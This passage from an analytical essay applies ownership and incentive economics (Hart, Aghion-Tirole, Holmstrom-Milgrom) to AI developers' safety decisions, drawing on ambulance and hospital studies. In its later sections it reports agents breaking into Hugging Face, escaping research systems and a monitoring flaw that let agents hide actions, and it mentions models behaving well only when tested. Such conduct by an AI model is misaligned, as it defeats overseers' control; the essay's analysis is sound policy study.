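| Patients left at home | No | 3.2 points more, from about 10 per cent |
| Patients admitted to hospital within a day | No | 1.2 points fewer |
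| Deaths within a day | No | 0.1 points more |
| Deaths within three years | No | 0.42 points more, from about 31 per cent |

The private firms did better on the measures the county tracked but worse on other outcomes, as expected from the 1997 model. The seemingly small rise in deaths within three years amounts to about 420 extra deaths for each year of private service.

Private crews were also more likely to record a vague diagnosis, such as "general other", and identified fewer heart attacks and strokes. They recorded cardiac arrests, which are hard to miss, about as often as public crews did. The firms did not earn more by leaving patients at home, so Knutsson and Tyrefors attribute the difference to savings on staff. Private employees worked at least 17 per cent more hours for about 10 per cent more pay, and about 21 per cent left their employer each year, compared with 13 per cent at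 the public operator. The contract required a specialist nurse in every emergency ambulance, but it couldn't ensure that the nurse was experienced or well rested.

If the whole effect came from the extra patients left at home, their risk of dying within a year rose by an estimated 8 percentage points. Only about a third of them would have been admitted to hospital. If the harm fell only on that third, their risk rose by more than 20 points, which is a large increase to attribute to a missed admission. Worse treatment at the scene may have contributed.

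An hour of private service cost €93.90, compared with €116.70 for public service, so the county saved about €6.2 million a year. On the study's most cautious assumptions, the lost years of life were worth €10 million a year, about 1.6 times the saving. Cuts this harmful can't happen in the 1997 model, which assumes that the buyer notices any loss of quality. If the county had known about the deaths, it could have paid the firms to spend more on staff and still come out ahead. But it apparently didn't know, and researchers needed a million patient records to find the deaths.

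The study's main weakness is that it compares one public operator with two or three private ones. The public company may have been unusually well run for reasons largely unrelated to its ownership. The study did check whether better nurses simply preferred the public operator's central stations. The results held among stations in or near the inner city, and nurses moved between the two sectors at similar rates in both directions.

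Tyrefors and Knutsson (2020), in *Privata ambulanser snabbare men fler patienter dör* ("Private ambulances faster but more patients die"), argue that if the county fined firms for deaths, crews might take people to hospital unnecessarily and overload the emergency departments. Stockholm has since changed its requirements for ambulance firms. Tyrefors is now leading IFN's *Procure Better* project to test whether stricter requirements and a more expert buyer solve the problem.

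### Hospitals and nursing homes

The largest effect comes from the United States. *Is There a VA Advantage?* (Chan, Card and Taylor, 2023) studied veterans aged 65 and over who could go either to a public hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) or to a private hospital paid for by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people. Veterans who choose VA hospitals are sicker on average, according to NBER's *VA Hospital Care Improves Health and Lowers Cost*, so a simple comparison would make these hospitals look worse than they are. The study therefore used the fact that it is partly chance which ambulance picks up a patient, and that the ambulance affects which hospital the patient goes to.

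One study found that going to a public Veterans Affairs hospital rather than a private one cut the risk of dying within 28 days by 4.5 percentage points, or 46 per cent, and spending over the same period by 21 per cent. The lower spending contradicts the 1997 model, in which costs are always lower under private ownership. But the model assumes the government pays a fixed price, whereas private doctors in the United States often earn more by treating more.

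Ownership alone is unlikely to have nearly halved the death rate. In related work, Chan and his co-authors pointed to other features of the VA, as reported in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Study suggests veterans are more likely to survive after receiving emergency care* (2022): a long-established shared system of patient records, care organised around primary care, very low charges for veterans, and salaried doctors. A private hospital chain could adopt some of these features, and a new public hospital would not automatically have them.

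Private owners also differ. Atul Gupta and co-authors studied American nursing homes bought by private equity firms, which typically buy companies with borrowed money and try to sell them at a profit within a few years. After a purchase, the homes took in healthier patients, which would have hidden any decline in care. Correcting for this using the distance between patients' homes and the nursing homes, they estimated that private equity ownership raised patients' short-term risk of death by about 11 per cent. The homes also employed fewer nurses. Since most American nursing homes are for-profit, the finding has more to do with how hard an owner pursues profit than with whether the owner is public or private.

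Elderly care in Sweden showed the opposite result. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, Mats Bergman and co-authors used data from 1990 to 2009 and found that death rates fell after privatisation. Competition increased at the same time, so the improvement may not come from private ownership. Knutsson and Tyrefors also cite a German study in which for-profit hospitals did at least as well as public ones for common diagnoses. They suggest that private care did worse in Stockholm because patients couldn't choose their provider. That fits the 1997 model, though Hart and colleagues expected choice to help less in health care than in schools.

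### What carries over to AI

The people most at risk from a careless AI developer may have no more choice of developer than a patient has of ambulance operator. A legal minimum for safety staff or computing power could also fall short, as Stockholm's rule about nurses did, because a developer could comply and still give its researchers too little time to investigate a worrying result.

Mississippi's private prisons supplied the misconduct records that affected their own income. AI developers also run many of the tests that inform their release decisions, but they gain from finding fewer problems, whereas the prisons gained from recording more. Mukherjee suggests that states appoint committees to check whether violations are genuine. The equivalent for AI would be outside reviewers who can rerun a sample of a developer's tests and see its unpublished results.

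These studies would be much harder to repeat on AI developers, because there are only a few frontier developers and serious accidents are rare. At a death rate of 31 per cent, a simple comparison needs roughly 190,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap of 0.42 percentage points. Researchers could count smaller incidents instead, but they would face the same problem as the officials in Tennessee, because the developer that reports the most incidents may simply be the most honest.

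AI developers also make money differently from Stockholm's ambulance firms, which bid for a fixed fee and so had to save on staff to make a profit. Developers earn money from customers and offer very high pay to compete for researchers, so they are more likely to save on testing time and computing power than on wages. A county can replace an ambulance firm when the contract ends, but a government that is only one of an AI company's many customers has no such power.

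The VA differs from private hospitals in more than ownership, and a state-owned laboratory would also differ from a private one in other ways. If the government bought an existing AI company, it would take over that company's testing methods, good or bad. The VA study is therefore weak evidence that such a purchase would improve safety, even though it found the largest advantage for a public operator.

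## Who can pause, retrain or shut down a model

At an AI developer, residual control includes the right to stop a training run, hold back a finished model, retrain it, withdraw it, or refuse particular uses of it. Hart's 1986 paper with Grossman and his 1990 paper with John Moore set out a theory of who should hold such rights. The prison in the 1997 paper is a single asset, but an AI model depends on several assets, often with different owners.

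### The assets behind a model

| Asset | Who controls it | What that control allows |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (the numbers that training produces, which make up the model) | The developer, unless it has published them | Retraining the model or withdrawing it |
| Chips | Google and Meta own most of theirs, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent many from cloud providers | The developer chooses which jobs to run, but a cloud provider can cut it off |
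| Training data and code | The developer, apart from what it licenses | Training a replacement |
| Skills | The staff | Doing any of this well |

A developer controls a model only as long as it controls every copy. Meta published the weights of its Llama models, so it can't withdraw them. A developer can also lose control of a copy it sells privately. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the US government dropped its claim, in a court case described below, that Anthropic could tamper after delivery with Claude Gov, a version of its model for government users.

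A cloud provider's power over a developer depends on how easily the developer can switch providers. Suppose finishing a training run is worth $300 million to a developer, and its cloud provider threatens to cut it off. If the developer had no alternative, an even split of that value would give the provider $150 million. If the developer could move to another provider for $40 million, the current provider could get only $20 million, half of what the developer saves by staying. For the same reason, a provider that cut off a dangerous run could delay it but not end it unless other providers also refused.

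According to Hart, the 1990 paper concludes that assets that work best together should have one owner, and that people with indispensable skills should own the assets they work with. Weights are useless without chips, but chips from another provider will usually do. So the theory gives a government little reason to buy data centres to control a model. The point about skills is a bigger problem for nationalisation.

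### Skills that no owner can buy

Suppose that retraining a dangerous model would be worth $100 million to the public if the team that built it did the work, and $40 million if outsiders did. While the company owns the weights, the government can't have the model retrained without the company's agreement, so the two split the $100 million evenly. If the government takes over the weights, it could get $40 million by using outsiders, so it splits only the other $60 million evenly with the team and ends up with $70 million.

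But if strangers couldn't retrain the model at all, the government would gain nothing from the takeover, because it would get $50 million with or without the weights. If strangers can do part of the work, the takeover cuts the team's share from $50 million to $30 million, so the team has less reason to learn how the model works.

A government can seize a model's weights quickly, but it can't make the developer's staff work hard, because they can resign or do the minimum. Staff have the same power under private ownership. In 2023, OpenAI's employees used the threat of resigning to bring back a chief executive whom the board had dismissed.

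This reasoning favours ownership by the staff, or by a company in which they hold many shares. The argument changes if the government must contribute something nobody else can, such as classified knowledge of how attackers would misuse a model. The government has less reason to build up that knowledge if a private owner can ignore it or demand money to act on it.

### Formal and real authority

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole pointed out in 1997 that a person with the right to decide often just approves what someone better informed recommends. They call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over the decision "real authority".

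In their model, a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the superior finds out, she picks her favourite. If only the subordinate finds out, he recommends his own favourite, and she approves it because it is better than doing nothing. If neither finds out, they do nothing, since a project chosen blindly could be terrible. The more often the superior finds out for herself, the less often the subordinate's recommendation matters, so he puts less effort into finding out.

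Suppose staff at a state-owned laboratory see signs that a model is deceiving its testers during training. Of the several possible responses, the best is worth $100 million to the government. The table assumes that the staff's chance of identifying the best response is proportional to how often their recommendation would determine the decision. It leaves out the cost of investigating.

| | Light supervision | Close supervision |
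|---|---|---|
| The official knows the best response | 10% | 50% |
| The staff know which response they prefer | 80% | 44% |
| The staff's recommendation decides | 72% | 22% |
| Nobody knows what to do | 18% | 28% |
| Expected value if the staff's favourite response is worth $90 million to the government | $75 million | $70 million |
| Expected value if it is worth $30 million | $32 million | $57 million |

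Close supervision is worthwhile here only if the government values the staff's preferred response at less than about $80 million. The government therefore has more reason to closely supervise staff who care mainly about capability than staff who share its concern for safety. But closer supervision also raises the chance that nobody knows what to do from 18 to 28 per cent.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, no project goes ahead if nobody knows which one to choose, and this does little harm. A training run, however, continues if nobody acts, which could be the most dangerous response, so it matters what happens by default.

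In August 2026, OpenAI made pausing the default response to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In November the company introduced a central system called Control Room, described in The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. It can stop a model within 35 seconds of a decision, and if Control Room itself fails, it blocks all requests to the models it covers. Another AI model monitors the training of every frontier model and can order a stop.

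A government with the formal right to stop a run would depend on these systems and on the people who understand them. In October the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research reported several flaws, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

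The government also relied on others for information in June, when it restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model because it believed that someone had found a way round the model's safeguards. Press reports suggest that Amazon Web Services, a cloud provider, had alerted officials, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026). Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. The episode left it unclear who has the formal authority to restrict a frontier model, but if the press reports are right, a private company had some of the real authority.

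### The pauses of 2026

The managers of OpenAI and Anthropic held the right to make each of the decisions in the table below.

| Decision | Known cost | Would a state-owned laboratory have faced the same choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause (February) | No direct cost, but less trust in later promises | Yes, since an agency can also rewrite its own policy |
| OpenAI pauses some training (summer) | Two weeks for models meant for release, longer for its largest planned run | Yes, if it trained similar agents |
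| Anthropic pauses its riskier reinforcement learning (summer) | Several weeks | Yes, if it trained similar agents |
| OpenAI pauses its most capable models (September) | Eleven days | Yes, if it trained similar agents |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Sales of a model planned for October | Yes, though it might have had officials waiting for the model instead of customers |
| Anthropic delays its next model (November) | At least six weeks | Only if its officials wanted a higher safety standard |

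OpenAI's first pause came after its AI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI stopped using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models meant for release. The company said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It gave no total, but estimated that monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covers. At that rate, a developer would need another $200 million of computing power to monitor $1 billion worth.

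OpenAI paused frontier model training again in September, after a model in training got limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the models resumed on 1 October, though OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October. By then it had cut off internet access during frontier training.

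OpenAI's pause in training seems to have produced safety work. The company had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and some reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws before training resumed. It expects to need more pauses as new problems appear, according to the Norwegian report *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* in Teknisk Ukeblad.

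In late September OpenAI also abandoned the release of Astra's successor after it did worse in safety tests, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), which cites the *Wall Street Journal*. A state-owned laboratory might not have lost sales from such a decision, but the agencies that wanted the model could still have pressed for its release and might have been harder to refuse than customers.

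Amodei said Anthropic's six-week delay came from a decision to require a higher standard of safety before training its next models, not from an accident, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Dozens of engineers had already moved from capability work to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

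These decisions show that private owners will sometimes accept a delay that no law requires. Politicians and experts were already calling for restraint, though, so it's unclear what the owners would do without outside pressure. Outsiders also can't easily judge whether any of the pauses lasted long enough.

In February Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling risks from more powerful models. In the earlier version, Anthropic pledged to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. According to press reports at the time, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nobody outside the company could enforce the pledge, because a company's promise to itself is not a contract and the owner can rewrite it. OpenAI has similarly promised to slow or stop development if continuing would pose an "unacceptable safety risk", but it decides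 which risks are unacceptable.

Anthropic's pauses later in the year show that a company can pause without a pledge. The pledge would have mattered most if Anthropic had wanted to continue despite inadequate safeguards, but the company was free to drop it in that situation. A state-owned laboratory could also drop an internal policy, but not a statute.

### Who decides on military uses

The most public dispute over control in 2026 was about a finished model. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarises the appeals court's account. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited using its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of War (the former Department of Defense), told his staff to put "any lawful use"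 language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused.

Anthropic's refusal put more at risk than its defence contract, which was worth up to $200 million. On 3 March Hegseth declared Claude a supply chain risk, which could also stop military contractors from using it in their work for the department. Anthropic went to court against two versions of this declaration, made under different laws. In August a California judge found one of them to be "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). The ruling left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

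In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other declaration by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the department had shown that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a potential operation would breach its terms. The court also relied on Anthropic having trained the model and being able, in theory, to update it. In effect, it accepted that the control a supplier keeps can be a security risk even if the supplier means no harm.

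Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the court had overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

If the government had owned Anthropic, it could have lifted the two restrictions, on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, by itself, and the company could have kept them only if the government or Congress wanted them. People who consider these uses serious dangers would therefore lose a safeguard under state ownership. The private safeguard is also fragile, because Anthropic could drop it and the department can buy from other developers. A supporter of state control can reasonably object that an elected government, not a company, should decide how its army fights, but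 that argument concerns legitimacy and doesn't imply that the model would do less harm.

### How fear of losing control reduces investment

Both sides of this dispute feared what economists call hold-up. This happens when one party depends on another, which then uses its control to demand better terms. Hart's power plant can avoid this dependence without buying the mine by building at an equal distance from several mines, even if it pays more for transport. The department could similarly buy from several developers and make it easy to switch its systems between them.

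Anthropic had worked on adapting Claude for classified use before the department demanded new terms. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court in October that the ruling could discourage developers from setting up safeguards. They argued that no company could keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to exclusion (reported in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

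A possible takeover creates the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose that a company can spend *x* million dollars on a system for monitoring its models, and that the system would be worth 20√x million dollars to the company. It does best to spend $100 million on a system worth $200 million. Now suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the government will take over the company and pay nothing for the system. The expected value falls to 14√x million dollars, and the company spends only $49 million. If the government credibly promised to refund the company's spending in a takeover, spending would return to $100 million.

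American law requires the government to pay market value for property it takes, which may protect investment in capability better than investment in safety. Investors value models that customers want but may attach little value to a monitoring system. If the market value of the company in the example reflected only a quarter of what the system was worth, the company would spend about $60 million on it. If its market value fully reflected its spending on capability, the possibility of a takeover would not reduce that spending.

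The threat of nationalisation can also increase safety investment. If a takeover would cost shareholders $200 billion, safety work that made one less likely by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $200 million to them. Whether the threat increases or reduces safety investment therefore depends on what would prompt the government to step in. If accidents would, the company has a reason to prevent them, but if the government might take over the most capable developer regardless of its safety record, the threat only makes the company less sure of keeping what it builds.

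AI executives have openly discussed a government takeover. In March, Futurism quoted Altman as saying that it might be better if the government built artificial general intelligence, though a takeover didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory". The possibility doesn't seem to have deterred investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November, during its dispute with the department. But developers spend most of their money on computing power, so the share sale is weak evidence about whether Anthropic would have invested more in safety without the threat.

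## Staff incentives when capability is measured and safety is not

An owner can decide to invest in safety, but employees do the work, and they divide their time partly according to what their employer rewards. An AI developer can easily see whether a new model writes better code or brings in more revenue, but has much more difficulty seeing whether a researcher has looked thoroughly for signs that the model deceives its testers.

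Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how an employer should set pay when some parts of the job are measured and others are not. They begin with a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which standardised tests hardly measure.

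### Two tasks and one bonus

Suppose that a researcher divides her effort between capability work, *x*, and safety work, *y*. Her employer pays her a bonus of α (alpha) for each unit of capability work. It can't measure safety work and so can't pay for it, but she cares about safety herself, and each unit of safety work is worth *m* to her. She chooses *x* and *y* to maximise

αx + my − (x² + y²)/2 − kxy

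The last two terms are the cost of her effort. If *k* is positive, the tasks compete, because effort on one makes effort on the other more tiring. She keeps working until another unit of either task is no longer worth the effort, which gives

x = (α − km)/(1 − k²) and y = (m − kα)/(1 − k²)

With m = 0.5 and k = 0.5, a bonus of 0.5 leads her to do 1/3 of a unit of each kind of work. If the employer doubles the bonus to 1, she does one unit of capability work and no safety work, although she cares about safety as much as before.

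While the researcher does both tasks, each extra unit of capability work displaces *k* units of safety work. If the employer values a unit of capability work at *v* and a unit of safety work at *s*, the extra unit is worth only *v* − *ks*, which is also the best bonus under Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula. In this example, she does both tasks when the bonus is between 0.25 and 1, only safety work below 0.25, and only capability work above 1. The table assumes that *v* and *s* are both 1. The total value includes her effort and her satisfaction from safety work, since both affect the salary she will accept.

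| Bonus | Capability work | Safety work | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 (the best bonus) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| No bonus needed, because the employer can see and direct all her work | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.17 |

If only capability mattered, the best bonus would be 1, so the unmeasured task halves it to 0.5. If a unit of safety work is worth 1.5 or more, the employer should pay no bonus. Luck lowers the bonus further if the researcher dislikes risk. The employer then divides v − ks by 1 + rσ²(1 − k²), where *r* is her dislike of risk and σ² is how much luck affects the measured result. If rσ² is 1/3, the best bonus falls from 0.5 to 0.4. Once rσ² exceeds about 0.44, the best bonus is zero, because the researcher would want more compensation for the risk than the change in her work is worth.

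Private and public owners can use the same formula but may put different numbers into it. A company that bears only a fifth of the harm from poor safety work would set *s* at 0.2 and the bonus at 0.9, and the researcher would do only 0.07 units of safety work. The problem in that case is how little the owner values safety, and a government that valued it as little as the company did would set the same bonus.

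The result also depends on the tasks competing. If skills or tools from one task make the other easier, *k* is negative, and a capability bonus increases safety work. With k = −0.5, the best bonus rises to 1.5 and she does 1.67 units of safety work. A researcher who builds tools to inspect a model's reasoning may well find it easier to fix the model's mistakes. But the tasks still compete for limited hours and computing power. When Anthropic raised its safety standard in November, it moved dozens of engineers away from capability work.

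### When a fixed wage is best

Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a fixed wage can be the best contract even if the measured task is valuable and the worker doesn't mind risk. In their example, a customer hires a builder to renovate a house and can measure whether he finishes on time but not how much attention he gives to detail. The job is worthless if he gives none. The builder has to divide his attention between speed and detail, so any bonus for finishing on time makes him give all of it to speed.

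A fixed wage works here because people don't dislike all work. Up to a point, the builder is happy to work without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he follows the customer's wishes. A researcher on a fixed salary might also be willing to spend a week on an odd test result if her manager asks.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the less an employer rewards good work in someone's main job, the more side activities it should ban. They suggest that a bureaucracy's rigid rules may be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. A state-owned laboratory with fixed salaries would therefore have more reason than a company to restrict consulting and personal projects, which might put off some researchers.

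### Why governments can keep rewards low-powered

Economists call rewards that rise steeply with a measured result high-powered, and rewards that hardly depend on it low-powered. A company can also pay fixed salaries, so the multitask model doesn't by itself favour public ownership. The argument for public ownership is that a government may find low-powered rewards easier to maintain.

*The Internal Organization of Government* (Tirole, 1993) gives several reasons why rewards in government tend to depend only weakly on performance. Public agencies usually have several goals, many of them hard to measure, with no agreement on how much each should count. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, has to reduce pollution at a reasonable cost to industry. Many agencies also have no rivals to compare their results with. And their ultimate owners, the voters, disagree with one another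 and change their minds, whereas a company's shareholders mostly want it to be worth more. Tirole stresses that these differences between government and companies are a matter of degree.

*Incentives in Markets, Firms, and Governments* (Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian, 2007) explains why a company might want to tie rewards only weakly to measured results and still fail to do so. In their model, teachers can put effort into real teaching or into drilling pupils for the test. Both raise test scores, but only real teaching helps the child. Parents see only the scores, and they offer higher wages to teachers whose pupils did well because scores partly reflect the teacher's ability. Teachers therefore work to raise scores, and the strength of this incentive depends on how much scores reveal about ability, which no one chooses.

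Suppose that real teaching and drilling have the same diminishing returns (proportional to the square root of effort), but drilling raises scores only half as much. A teacher will then spend one hour drilling for every four hours of real teaching, however strong the reward. The best reward is 80 per cent of the full value of the teaching. If drilling raises scores as much as teaching, the best reward falls to 50 per cent.

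A school can weaken the reward for raising test scores by putting teachers in teams, so that parents can't tell which teacher raised them. But the school's owner profits from high scores and is tempted to secretly pay more to the teachers who produce them. Acemoglu and colleagues think a government may resist this temptation better. When it provides the schooling, parents have less to compare its results with, and a politician's re-election depends on many things besides test scores. They don't claim a complete theory, and they leave out the political pressures they consider the most important influence on government behavior.

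At an AI developer, the equivalent of the test score is a successful release or a high place on a public ranking of models. Rivals can see these results and try to hire the people responsible, so a company that flattened its pay could lose them. But the government's advantage in this theory comes largely from limiting comparison. A single state laboratory competing with several private ones would not limit it much, because officials could see with every release how far behind the laboratory was. The argument would apply better if the government took over all the American developers, though officials could still compare their models with Chinese ones.

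*Public and Private Bureaucracies* (Williamson, 1999) offers a different defence of low-powered rewards. Williamson argues that public bureaucracy suits only some activities. He concentrates on what the political scientist James Q. Wilson called sovereign transactions, such as foreign affairs, where it matters most that officials are loyal and honest. A diplomat who received a bonus for each treaty would have a reason to sign bad ones. Deciding whether a dangerous model is ready for release may be similar, since the public needs an honest answer more than a fast one.

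Dagdeviren and Robertson argue that Williamson's criteria of integrity, low-powered incentives and secure employment do not consistently show whether an activity should be public or private. This objection is somewhat persuasive for AI, because a company could give its safety reviewers fixed salaries and secure jobs, and a state laboratory could hire contractors who earn bonuses for speed.

### What low-powered rewards cannot do

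Removing the capability bonus stops it from drawing staff away from safety work, but gives them no new reason to do that work. In the example, the researcher then does 0.5 units of safety work, compared with 1.33 if her employer could direct all her work. If she didn't care about safety, she would do none, whatever the capability bonus. Weak bonuses therefore lead to safety work only if staff care about safety, and some of these staff choose an employer for its mission. Such bonuses also do little to encourage difficult new ideas, a problem the public manager has in the 1997 model too.

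A fixed salary doesn't remove ambition. Tirole points out that officials work to impress whoever might promote, hire or re-elect them, which can lead them to concentrate on one visible goal. A defence official whose superiors judge him by whether his weapons programmes start and survive has little reason to control their costs.

Suppose an able official has an 80 per cent chance of success at a task if she gives it all her attention, and a 40 per cent chance at each of two tasks if she splits her attention between them. Splitting gives her only a 64 per cent chance of at least one success, so if one success is enough to prove her ability, she will concentrate on a single task. She would split her attention only if her superiors expected success at both.

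The visible goal at a state-owned laboratory could be catching up with the best private model, or it could be safety. Tirole suggests that a law, a strong leader or professional norms can determine which goal officials pursue. For example, the emphasis of a US Federal Trade Commission case depends on whether lawyers or economists handle it. By the same reasoning, a laboratory whose senior staff built their reputations in safety research would probably give safety more attention than one whose leaders came from product teams.

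Governments can also create strong incentives for safety, with mixed results. China set its provinces annual ceilings on accidental deaths, and officials whose provinces exceeded them were less likely to be promoted. *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (Fisman and Wang, 2017) found that reported deaths often fell just below the ceilings, which suggests that officials manipulated some of the figures. A state laboratory with an annual limit on reported incidents might also manipulate its figures.

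### Separate jobs and conditions for release

A private company can also protect safety work without giving up bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer should often give the easily measured tasks to one employee and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. It can then pay a high bonus for the measured tasks without drawing effort away from the rest. In their model, the employee with the hard-to-measure tasks gets weaker rewards and less strenuous work.

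An AI company can separate safety work from capability work by giving safety researchers their own team and fixed salaries. But Holmstrom and Milgrom warn that their model exaggerates how easily an employer can separate tasks. An engineer who trains models makes daily decisions that affect safety, such as whether to investigate a warning, and a company can't transfer all of those decisions to another team.

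A company can also make safety a condition of release. Suppose the researcher in the example receives a bonus of 1 for capability work, but only if she does at least 1/3 of a unit of safety work. She will do exactly 1/3, along with 0.83 units of capability work. Compared with the best simple bonus, she does the same amount of safety work and 2.5 times as much capability work, and the total value rises from 0.67 to 0.79. The condition works better than a lower bonus, as long as somebody can check that she meets it.

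Developers can measure some kinds of safety, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, how long an expert needs to get past its safeguards and how quickly they can stop it. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after poor test results suggests that such measurements can block a release. But these measurements don't show whether a model behaves well only because it can tell that it is being tested. Paying safety staff for good results on existing tests may draw them away from looking for dangers that those tests miss.

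### Pay inside AI companies

Little is public about how AI developers set individual bonuses, but several pay staff partly in shares or similar claims on the company's value. These claims gain value when investors expect more revenue, and releases are an important source of it. In April 2026, Olson wrote in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that OpenAI's new board members were putting it under more pressure to deliver returns to investors.

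Shares give most employees little incentive to work harder, because one person's work hardly changes the value of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. They matter more for decisions that staff influence together, such as whether to postpone a release. If a delay lowered the company's value by 2 per cent, an employee with $5 million in shares would lose $100,000, while someone on a fixed salary at a state laboratory would lose nothing.

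Shares can also give her a reason to support the delay. If an accident would halve the company's value and the delay reduced the chance of one by five percentage points, waiting would be worth $125,000 to her. But this calculation includes only the company's losses. If most of the harm fell on outsiders and investors barely reacted, she would be better off with an immediate release.

Shares can also discourage staff from speaking out. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, until 2024 departing OpenAI employees had to sign an agreement that let the company take back shares they had already earned if they criticised it in public. Those who refused to sign would lose their shares too. Altman said that he hadn't known about the provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it and that the company was changing its exit papers. Still, the threat may have kept people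 quiet. Staff are among the few who can judge whether a company does its safety work properly, so a rule like this makes it harder for outsiders to find out.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

OpenAI tried something like the separate jobs that Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend. On 5 July 2023 it announced a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike were to lead it. According to Laptop Mag's *A year ago today, OpenAI launched a bold four-year plan* (2024), the company aimed to solve the problem within four years and dedicated 20 per cent of the computing power it had "secured to date" to the work.

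Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got anything close to that amount. OpenAI set computing budgets every quarter, and its managers routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips between budgets. The company didn't respond to Kahn's questions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

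The promise was also vague about timing. One source said the team never learned whether it would get 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent for the first three years and most of the rest at the end. Even if OpenAI had made the promise in a contract, a court would have struggled to find a breach before the four years ended.

Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and played no further part in the team's work after Altman returned. Most of Kahn's sources said the team's problems getting computing power then worsened, because it had lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. One source disagreed and said the problems had existed from the start. Either way, having a separate team protected the researchers' time but not their computing power, which still depended on managers who also had products to launch.

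Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25, moving its members to other jobs. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who left after them, including cofounder John Schulman.

In reply to Leike, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, promised to keep raising the standard of safety work. Kahn describes their plan as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical work to make future models safe. They may have been right that testing was more useful, but the multitask model would also predict this shift, because managers can get test results within weeks, while theoretical work on future systems may give them nothing to measure for years.

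Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz examined the promise in a *New Yorker* investigation of Altman in April 2026. According to Tech Brew, they reported that the team had received only about 1 to 2 per cent of the computing power, on the oldest hardware. Altman told the magazine that OpenAI would still run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

Kahn's sources found that the team's allocation was far below 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which was all that the promise covered. A figure of 1 to 2 per cent means little without its base, because if the company used ten times the computing power it had secured by that date over the four years, it could keep its promise in full with 2 per cent of the total.

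Since summer 2026, OpenAI has used a lot of computing power for a different kind of safety work, monitoring its AI agents. This monitoring does not replace research on controlling much smarter systems, but OpenAI's managers have a more obvious reason to fund it because they have already seen agents escape.

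## What a state-owned laboratory would try to achieve

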